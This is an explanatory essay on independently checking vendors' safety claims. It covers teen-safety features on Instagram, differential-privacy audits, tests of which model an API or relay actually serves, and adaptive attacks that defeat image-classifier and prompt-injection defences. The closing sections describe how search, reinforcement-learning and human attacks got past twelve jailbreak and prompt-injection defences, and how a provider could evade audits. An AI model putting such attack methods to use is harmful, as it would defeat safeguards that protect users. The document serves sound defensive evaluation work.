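(Fairplay's breakdown of the red group, nine features that testers could not trigger and 20 that they could easily evade, adds up to only 29.)

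The three-minute rule is a well-written claim because it gives the threat model and the threshold in one line, and anyone with a phone and a stopwatch can repeat the test. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, ran a similar test by removing the space from a two-word search phrase that Instagram blocked for teenagers. The altered phrase brought up anorexia-related content. Reuters also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Meta said it had since dealt with the concerns about search terms.

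The rule for green is less satisfactory because it combines two questions, whether a feature does what Meta said and whether it is the kind of feature the testers want. An activity dashboard worked as described but could not be rated green because teenagers have to turn it on themselves. Yet Fairplay describes the eight green features as the only ones that worked as advertised without limitations.

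According to First Amendment Watch, Meta complained that the testers rated many tools on what the testers wanted them to do. One example was a feature for hiding comments, which the testers criticised because it doesn't let users say why they hid a comment, although Meta had never promised that it would.

A second objection concerned Hidden Words, a filter for offensive language. The testers sent a message from one teen account to another urging the recipient to commit suicide, and Instagram delivered it without a warning. In The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, Meta says the filter was only meant for message requests, which come from people the user isn't connected to. Fairplay quotes Meta as promising to filter "comments and DM requests". If the two test accounts were already connected, the message fell outside that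 promise, though its delivery is still alarming. Writing down the population of uses before the test would have settled this.

Meta also said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. That may well be true even if most of the tools are easy to evade, since many teenagers never try. Fairplay makes no claim about how often harm occurs, and Meta's statement included no figures, so neither side has given evidence for or against the other's claim.

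The campaign groups behind the Fairplay report want stricter laws, and bereaved parents founded two of them. Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in the policy section and does not endorse legislation. Readers who distrust the groups can look at the academics' 2026 follow-up, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, which covers four platforms and has simpler rules. Laura Edelson of Northeastern and her colleagues asked whether each feature worked as the company claimed and whether a child would come across it. On Instagram, 20 of 29 features failed. Across all four platforms, 51 of 86 failed, but eight of those were only hard to find or set up. If those eight otherwise work, half the features did what the companies said.

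The companies largely disputed these findings too, as Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. TikTok told Northeastern University that an internal review had confirmed its features were working as intended. The company did not describe the review, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

### A guarantee with a proof

Some vendors offer a mathematical guarantee. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published statistics or from a model trained on that person's data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for private data sharing.

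Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes an extra record, say yours. A procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

P(output in S, with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, your record makes no difference to the output. A larger ε allows a larger difference, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

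An outsider can test this by attacking it. Suppose an attacker looks at the output and guesses whether your record was in the data. Let S be all the outputs for which the attacker guesses yes. The first probability is then the attacker's true positive rate (TPR), the share of yes guesses when your record was there. The second is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of yes guesses when it wasn't. So the definition requires that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and rearranging gives the check:

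ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If δ is close to zero and an attacker has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least the natural log of the ratio of those rates, ln 10, or about 2.3. A vendor who claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because an ε of 1 allows a true positive rate of at most 2.7% at that false positive rate.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this check on Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that other researchers had released as open-source code, not as a commercial product. Its inventors claimed an ε of 0.21, with a δ of 0.00001, for a model that recognises handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. The claimed result was about 30 times better than the state of the art.

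The Google team trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one image, which they had deliberately mislabelled and marked with a checkerboard pattern. They then measured each model's error on that image and guessed that the model had trained on it if the error was below 2.64. They had chosen the image and the cut-off in preliminary runs, and they discarded those models so that they would not test their attack on the data they had used to design it.

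The team guessed that the image was in the training data for 4,922 of the models trained on it and for 174 of those that were not. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, 174 false positives would allow only about 216 true positives. The team used confidence bounds on both rates to allow very generously for chance, and still found that ε had to be at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The fault was in the code. Training of this kind limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The programmers had divided the limit by the number of examples in each batch, although an earlier step had already accounted for batch size. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The inventors accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise. This makes the model much less accurate, so some of the thirtyfold advantage presumably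 came from the bug. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other differential privacy code.

The team trained 200,000 models to refute the claimed 0.21, but calculated that 1,000 would have been enough to reject it with 99% confidence. Training those would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

### One counterexample against many passes

A claim of differential privacy covers every possible record and every attacker, so one image and one simple attack were enough to refute it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a failed attack would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because another image might still have revealed a violation. An attack can only put a lower limit on ε, while a proof puts an upper limit on it if both the proof and the code are correct.

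A low result may also reflect a weak test. Training thousands of models is impractical for large systems, so some auditors train one model with many planted examples and try to guess which ones it saw. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines evidence that for some algorithms this method never reaches the true ε, however much data the auditor has. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* adds that auditors who see only inputs and outputs struggle with software that chains many components, and proposes letting them see some of the software's internals.

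Security claims are often universal. "Rowhammer-free" was one such claim, and the fact that 42 memory modules passed every known test did not confirm it. A buyer can still learn from a passed test which attacks the product withstood and how much effort the testers put in. An attacker would have to do better than the testers did to succeed.

A single failure does not refute a claim about a rate. A chatbot can give one teenager instructions and still meet "at most 2%", and a sepsis model can miss one case and still have the AUC its vendor claims. A large, representative sample can support such a claim about as well as it can refute it, as testing of the second version of Epic's model at four health systems showed. This works because patients don't try to fool the model. When people do try, the rate depends on their skill, and a good result again holds only for the attackers in the test.

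A counterexample must also be sound, which means that it comes from the product as sold, stays within the threat model and violates what the vendor promised. The Instagram search that worked without a space meets this standard if Meta promised to keep such content from teenagers, but the abusive message may not. A vendor can often answer a refutation by saying it meant something narrower. This is sometimes true, and the earlier wording should then show it. If the vendor adopts the narrower meaning only afterwards, the tester should record it as a new claim with a new date and keep the old result.

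## Getting access and proving which system was tested

Anyone re-measuring a memory module can buy one and keep it, but a chatbot runs on its vendor's computers. The vendor decides who can test it and can change it between requests, so testers need both suitable access and evidence of which version gave the answers.

### Four levels of access

Suppose a vendor claims that its chatbot won't write malicious software. What testers can conclude depends on how they reach the chatbot.

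| Access | What testers can do | What a result can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Use the app as any customer does | Whether they could get malware from the app that week | Which version answered, and which layer refused |
| API | Choose a model by name, write the system prompt, send thousands of requests | A success rate for one named model | Whether the app behaves the same way |
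| API with safeguards removed | Send the same requests without the filters, or to a version without refusal training | What the model can do if the safeguards fail | Whether a real attacker could get that far |
| Internal access | Read configurations, logs and deployment records | Whether customers get the system that the vendor evaluated | Whether outsiders should believe a finding they can't check |

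Testers can learn more with more than one level of access. In an invented example, they get working malware on 2% of requests through the API and on 60% after the vendor switches off its filters. This shows that the filters block most of the malware and that anyone who bypasses them can get it on most requests. Testers with only API access couldn't tell whether the filters or the model's training kept the rate at 2%. If they tested only the unfiltered model, they would report 60%, a much higher rate than customers get.

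Results also don't necessarily carry over between companies that serve the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API lacks that filter. A refusal rate measured on Azure therefore partly reflects Microsoft's filter.

Privileged access can make it harder to tell which version of a system produced a score. Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the score may not come from the deployed version. At present, only people with internal access, such as embedded evaluators, could check the vendor's records of what it deployed.

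### Names that outlive the model

Every API request includes a model name. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, should always refer to one fixed version. The provider can point an alias, such as gpt-5, to a new version at any time. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A researcher who recorded only "deepseek-chat" in a paper could have tested any of them.

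DeepSeek announced those changes. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date. The model itself may stay the same while the system prompt, a filter or the routing changes.

Silent updates break what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, the evidence linking the system in a published evaluation to the system users reach. To find out how much of this chain outsiders can establish, they scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations.

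One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, using rules fixed in advance, and linked each score to a quoted passage. The researchers searched for counterexamples whenever all nine companies scored zero on a question. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies again, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

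| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, partly |
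| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that system | 0 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Most publish a lot about safety, so the low scores don't come from a lack of testing. Chatbot apps are more opaque than APIs. Seven of the companies run both, and none of the seven discloses which dated model snapshot its app uses.

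The zero for matching responses to evaluations looks worse on a strict reading of the question than on a loose one. In their main analysis, Abraham and Bucknall ask for proof that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response are the ones the company evaluated. The model name in a response can't prove this, because the provider writes it. But their scoring guide requires only that an outsider can connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation. Anthropic documents that its model identifiers from Claude 4.6 onwards refer to fixed snapshots, and it states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. A reader who trusts Anthropic's labels can arguably make that connection, except for scores from other internal versions.

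### Trying to check GPT-5's safety scores

GPT-5 is one of the best documented models in the sample, yet an auditor who wants to repeat a safety measurement from its forty-page system card can't tell from the card which dated snapshot of the model produced the scores. OpenAI reports the results under "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines, while the API offers dated snapshots.

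The auditor could guess that OpenAI tested gpt-5-2025-08-07, since that snapshot has the launch date in its name. If the auditor tests this snapshot and gets a worse score than OpenAI did, OpenAI may have evaluated a different snapshot, changed a filter since then, or made a mistake, and the auditor can't tell which. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't help to reconstruct the original test, because it covers the whole service and not a particular version. OpenAI's terms also restrict benchmarking for competing systems, so some auditors would need a lawyer before they started.

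With one sentence in the system card naming the snapshot, testers would know which model to request. That wouldn't prove that OpenAI still uses the same filters, but any discrepancy testers found would at least apply to an identified version.

Some companies already do better at keeping versions fixed. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. Old versions remain available, so a tester can use the hash to request the same version a year later, provided that Replicate runs the version the hash identifies.

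### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Testers who can get a copy of the model from a source they trust don't have to rely on labels. They can send the same prompts to their copy and to the endpoint, the address where a company serves the model, and compare the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies will answer differently, and testers have to compare the distributions of answers.

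Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. It measures how often answers agree within each pile and between the two piles:

distance = agreement within the reference pile + agreement within the endpoint pile − 2 × agreement between the piles

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the reference copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the endpoint answers each half the time. Two answers from the reference agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the endpoint agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the reference agrees with one from the endpoint with probability 0.5 too. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the endpoint had the same 80:20 split as the reference, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the distance would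 be zero.

Real answers are longer, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character. Small samples also produce some distance by chance, so a tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the endpoint probably serves something different.

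In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test was much worse at telling 32-bit from 16-bit weights, so in the real audit the team flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions.

They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in summer 2024, all serving Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. At a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Perplexity failed on every model and Amazon on three, while Azure and Together AI passed on every model. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar, plus the cost of running the reference model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded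 Together AI and that the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

A flag doesn't prove that a model is worse or that anyone cheated. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the original's, so a changed sampling setting could be the cause. A fixed version can also differ from the original, as with Replicate's endpoint for a large Llama model, which was among the eleven flagged.

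### Auditing a provider that might notice

Gao and colleagues send the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could notice and route those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the endpoint each question only once, using questions from real chatbot conversations.

For each of 100 questions, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. The tester uses the local copy to score each answer, based on how far down the copy's list of likely next words each word of the answer appeared. The tester then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones by score. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many questions the ranks will spread evenly. If the endpoint serves something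 else, the ranks will tend to cluster.

An audit takes only 100 paid API calls, but the tester also needs a graphics processor to generate and score 10,000 answers locally. Zhu and colleagues rated the method by its chance of detecting an altered model, averaged over the share of traffic the provider sends to that model, from none to all.

| Secret alteration | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
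| Hidden system prompt that disables refusals | 86% to 90% |
| 4-bit quantization | 39% to 64% |
| 8-bit quantization | 5% to 13% |

The test has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it can barely detect some 8-bit versions. A hidden system prompt is a more worrying alteration for safety claims, and the test detects it well. When Zhu and colleagues tried the test on commercial services, it flagged Llama endpoints hosted by Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of runs.

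Zhu and colleagues' comparison also exposed a weakness in counting matching characters, as Gao and colleagues' test does. That test flagged a Mistral model at Hugging Face every time because the endpoint left out the space at the beginning of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the rate fell to 21%. They haven't tried their own method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

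### Resellers and the models they claim to sell

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell access everywhere, and many researchers can't afford their prices. Relay services offer access by forwarding requests to the official API, or claiming to. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial relay services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to a few special prompts. In 11 of the 24 cases, the tool matched the answers to a model other than the one advertised.

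In some cases, the service seemed to have substituted a cheaper model. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights. But in four of the eleven cases, the apparent substitute was larger or newer than the model requested, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to make such a swap deliberately, so some mismatches may be mistakes by the tool or the reseller. In trials with known substitutions, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the requested model and missed 5% of those serving a substitute. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% of the substitutes in the same trials.

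The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why identity checks alone are not enough. The tool recognised the correct model at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through these services, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The resold versions also appeared safer. Under one jailbreak, which hides a harmful request by reversing text, their answers got a harmfulness score of about 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the official model. A safety researcher using one of these services would have underestimated the risk from Google's model.

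Gao and colleagues' test detected no difference for this model on competition mathematics at any of the three services, but it did detect differences on both sets of harmful requests. An endpoint can match the original on some tasks and not on others, so testers should check it with the kind of prompts they will use in the experiment.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest method and the cheapest so far. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour, a model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester asks a relay five such questions 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. A standard chi-squared test measures the difference on each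 question. The tester then combines the five results, giving most weight to the questions with the clearest differences.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, with one model posing as the other. The test clearly told the models apart, including those from the same family. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Collecting the stored answers, which testers can reuse, cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

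These were controlled trials, so they don't show that any relay in actual use diverts requests. The method also has two weaknesses. A relay that recognises the five questions can send only those to the genuine model, and changed settings can make the test reject the genuine model. When a DeepSeek model had to answer in a particular style or format, the test accepted it as genuine at most 1% of the time. The method can also estimate the share of requests a relay diverts, but so far only in simulations that assume a constant share.

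False alarms caused by settings matter a great deal to someone accusing a relay of fraud, but less to a safety tester, who needs to know whether the endpoint behaves like the system in the claim and can investigate the reason for any mismatch afterwards.

### Who can supply the reference

Each of these comparisons needs answers of known origin. A tester can get them for Llama by downloading the weights from Meta, but the only source for a closed model such as GPT-5 is the company that sells it. A tester can use OpenAI's API to show that a reseller serves something else, but not to show that OpenAI serves something other than what it evaluated, because there is no independent copy of the evaluated system. Zhu and colleagues' method can't use an official API as its reference because it needs word probabilities from a model the tester runs locally.

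A tester can still check whether a closed model has changed by comparing its answers with its earlier ones. Some methods are cheap enough to run repeatedly, such as tracking the probabilities that some APIs report for each word. These comparisons only reveal changes made after the first measurement, and the change that mattered may have happened before it.

Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by a small image-recognition model, so the method won't be practical for chatbots soon.

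Outside evaluators could narrow the gap much more cheaply. A government institute that tests a model before release could also record its answers to 5,000 questions like Miao and colleagues', for roughly a dollar at their prices, and compare them with the public API's answers after launch. The institute would have to use the same settings both times and keep the questions secret so that the vendor could not adjust the model to pass. A mismatch would give the institute something concrete to ask the vendor about, though a match would not prove that the filters were the same.

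### The Llama 4 that Meta didn't release

In April 2025, a Meta model that the public could not download reached second place on LMArena, a prominent leaderboard where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

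Meta had just released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick for free. In the announcement, which Willison also quotes, Meta's head of generative AI advertised Maverick's performance and cost, adding that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Many users assumed the leaderboard entry was the public model until they tried the public model and noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

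LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard, where AiNews reports that it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

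Meta openly named the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta left out that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. Although this claim concerned popularity rather than safety, a vendor could just as easily publish a refusal rate from a specially cautious version. Outsiders caught the difference within days because Meta had released the weights and anyone could run them, whereas with a closed model they would have had to take Meta's word for which version was tested.

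*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 private Meta models tested on LMArena, 27 on its main leaderboard and 16 on its image leaderboard. Private testing is a normal part of development, but readers of a leaderboard need to know which entry corresponds to the product.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Testers may not have permission to run their tests. Of the nine companies on the Silent Updates Scorecard, six have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products. None of the other three, Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, scored above the average for transparency. Together AI, which hosts models, now prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so repeating the 2024 audit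 that it passed could break its rules.

Abraham and Bucknall treat a clause about competing products as a restriction on testing, which is debatable. As an example of enforcement, they cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a vague clause can deter a university, because its lawyers have to consider what the company could do.

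A company can also suspend an account without going to court. Testing a safeguard means sending the requests that the company's monitoring looks for, and losing the account halfway through can ruin an experiment.

Computer-misuse laws carry heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who legitimately have access don't violate the American law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This makes it less likely that breaking a chatbot's terms is a crime in itself. Testing an AI agent is riskier, because a successful attack may reach someone else's files or servers. Testers should set up their own accounts and machines as targets, or get written permission.

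Vendors have understandable reasons for limiting access. They don't want competitors to copy their models, and their monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Announcing every change to a filter could tell attackers what to try next, and keeping old versions available ties up expensive processors. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist stricter disclosure because it would raise their compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. Most of these reasons support keeping secret how safeguards work, but none is a good reason to refuse to say which snapshot produced a published safety score, since that would be of little use to an attacker.

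### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith or suspend those researchers' accounts. Abraham and Bucknall instead want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial intent and notify the provider within a fixed period.

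If researchers had to give notice before testing, a provider could treat their accounts differently. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers they were auditing, because doing so could have changed what the endpoints served. Requiring notice after the measurements but before publication would avoid this problem and still give the provider time to fix a flaw. Banning testers with commercial intent could exclude security firms like the one that found the flaw in Infineon's chips. A rule against testers with a stake in a competing product would address the providers' main worry more directly.

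A researcher with permission to test GPT-5 and full legal protection still could not prove which version had answered.

### What to record for every call

The provider may change the system without notice, so testers should save enough detail about each request that someone else can repeat it or explain why the result has changed.

| Item | Invented example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Places the call before or after an update |
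| Route | The developer's own API, from a server in Germany | Hosts can differ in filters and precision |
| Access | Paid account, filters on, vendor not informed | Shows which attackers the result applies to |
| Model name | Requested gpt-5, received gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Records where the alias pointed, according to the provider |
| Other identifiers | Request number, system fingerprint or hash | Helps the provider find the call in its logs |
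| Full input | System prompt, earlier messages, attachments, available tools | Allows an exact repeat |
| Settings | Output limit, reasoning effort, and temperature and random seed if available | Changed settings can look like a changed model |
| Full output | Raw text, error codes, filter notices, reason for stopping | Separates a model's refusal from a filter's block or a technical fault |

Testers can easily overlook the returned model name because many programs save only the text of the answer. Failed calls belong in the record too, because discarding requests that a filter blocked makes the attack success rate too high.

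For each session, testers should also save dated copies of the provider's model list, changelog, terms of service and system card. They can run a short identity check before the first call and after the last for a few cents, using Miao and colleagues' method. If the two checks give clearly different results, the system probably changed during the session, and testers shouldn't pool the session's test results.

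## Testing AI safeguards against attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is with published attacks that worked on older systems, but the vendor has probably built the safeguard with those attacks in mind, so it may stop them and still fail against new ones. Rowhammer researchers found that every existing attack failed on certain memory, but new attacks then corrupted it. AI researchers learned the same lesson between 2017 and 2020 by testing image-recognition software, and several of them now complain that the field ignored it when it moved on to chatbots.

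### Ten detectors that missed attacks aimed at them

An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a program misclassifies it. For example, the program might label a picture of a truck as a frog, even though a person still sees a truck. By 2017 most attempts to make programs classify such images correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead.

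Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from the first seven papers on the subject. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows how the developers trained it but has no copy, and one who knows everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than their inventors believed even against the attacker who didn't know about them. The attacker with full knowledge got past all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

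Two of the detectors caught at least 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not try to evade them. Carlini and Wagner then made their attack program search for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. It succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than before. On small colour photographs, about which the inventors had made no claims, the same detectors had to reject 40% of genuine images to catch 70% of altered ones.

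### How a defence can hide its weak points from a test

An attack program usually starts with a copy of the classifier. For each pixel, it calculates whether a slightly lighter or darker shade would push the classifier towards a mistake. Together these directions make up the gradient. The program changes all the pixels a little in those directions, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

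Some defences disrupt the attack program's calculation without removing the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten shades before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded shade the same, so the program calculates that its changes have no effect and stops making progress. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but this program can't find them.

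Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found three causes, with a remedy for each. Where a step such as rounding has no usable gradient, they used a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient. Where randomness in the defence makes the gradient different each time, they averaged over many random draws. Where a very long calculation makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, they restated the problem to remove that calculation.

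They then tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, with an attack that worked 45% of the time. The inventors of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Their own best attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and the team's attack reduced it to zero.

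The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The team couldn't refute the inventors' claims about these two. The better of the two models still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. This would be far too low for a security product, but its inventors had reported it accurately. They had also checked for all the symptoms of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues list.

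A buyer can check a vendor's own figures for some signs of a flawed test. A test is flawed if attackers without a copy of the system do better than attackers with one, or if random guessing finds weak points that a systematic search missed. An attack that may alter an image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the image entirely, so any failure means the attack itself is flawed.

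*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of inventors who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and got past all of them, although almost all of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

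Many inventors had tested their defence with an attack that someone else designed for an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had set their attack program to maximise a score that could be high even when the classifier got the image right, so a perfect search would still have failed. The team's attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors' and used only well-known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. The team concludes from this that adaptive testing can't be fully automated. They told all the inventors before publication, and all but one group, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

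These studies are better evidence of failure rates than the hardware cases, because the researchers didn't pick only the defences they had managed to break. One study covered the first seven papers on detection, another covered every qualifying paper at a conference, and the third reported on every defence the team had selected at the start. However, the studies share an author, Nicholas Carlini, who is exceptionally good at breaking defences, and they covered research prototypes rather than products. "Broken" also covers a range of outcomes. The 2020 team aimed to show that the inventors' figures were too high rather than to reduce accuracy to zero, though most of the defences ended up no better than having no defence.

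### Twelve defences for language models

Attackers have two main ways to misuse a language model. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model reads, as US government testers did when they hijacked ChatGPT Agent.

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a re-test of twelve defences against these attacks (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They argue that testing of such defences had become worse than testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier. Most developers reran fixed lists of old prompts. Some used general-purpose attack programs, but with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence.

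The team used four families of attack. In each, the attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. Gradient-based attacks calculate which words to change. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model writes the texts and the team adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. In search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, but its weights stay the same. In the fourth family, people write the attacks, and more than 500 entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

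| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Defences tested | Highest attack success rates the team highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate detector looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
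| Secret knowledge | A hidden check catches attackers who don't know about it | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, a fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The team tested Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from a benchmark called AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles a user's email, messages and travel bookings while an attacker tries to make it do something else. Against Spotlighting, the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adaptive rate is measured per goal rather than per attempt, and the search could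 make up to 800 attempts at each combination.

The full results show how much depends on the model behind the defence.

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive search, no defence | Adaptive search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
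| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist prompt injection and one of the twelve defences. Without Spotlighting, its attack success rate was only 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely with no added defence, so a vendor could test a useless filter on this model and truthfully report an attack success rate of zero.

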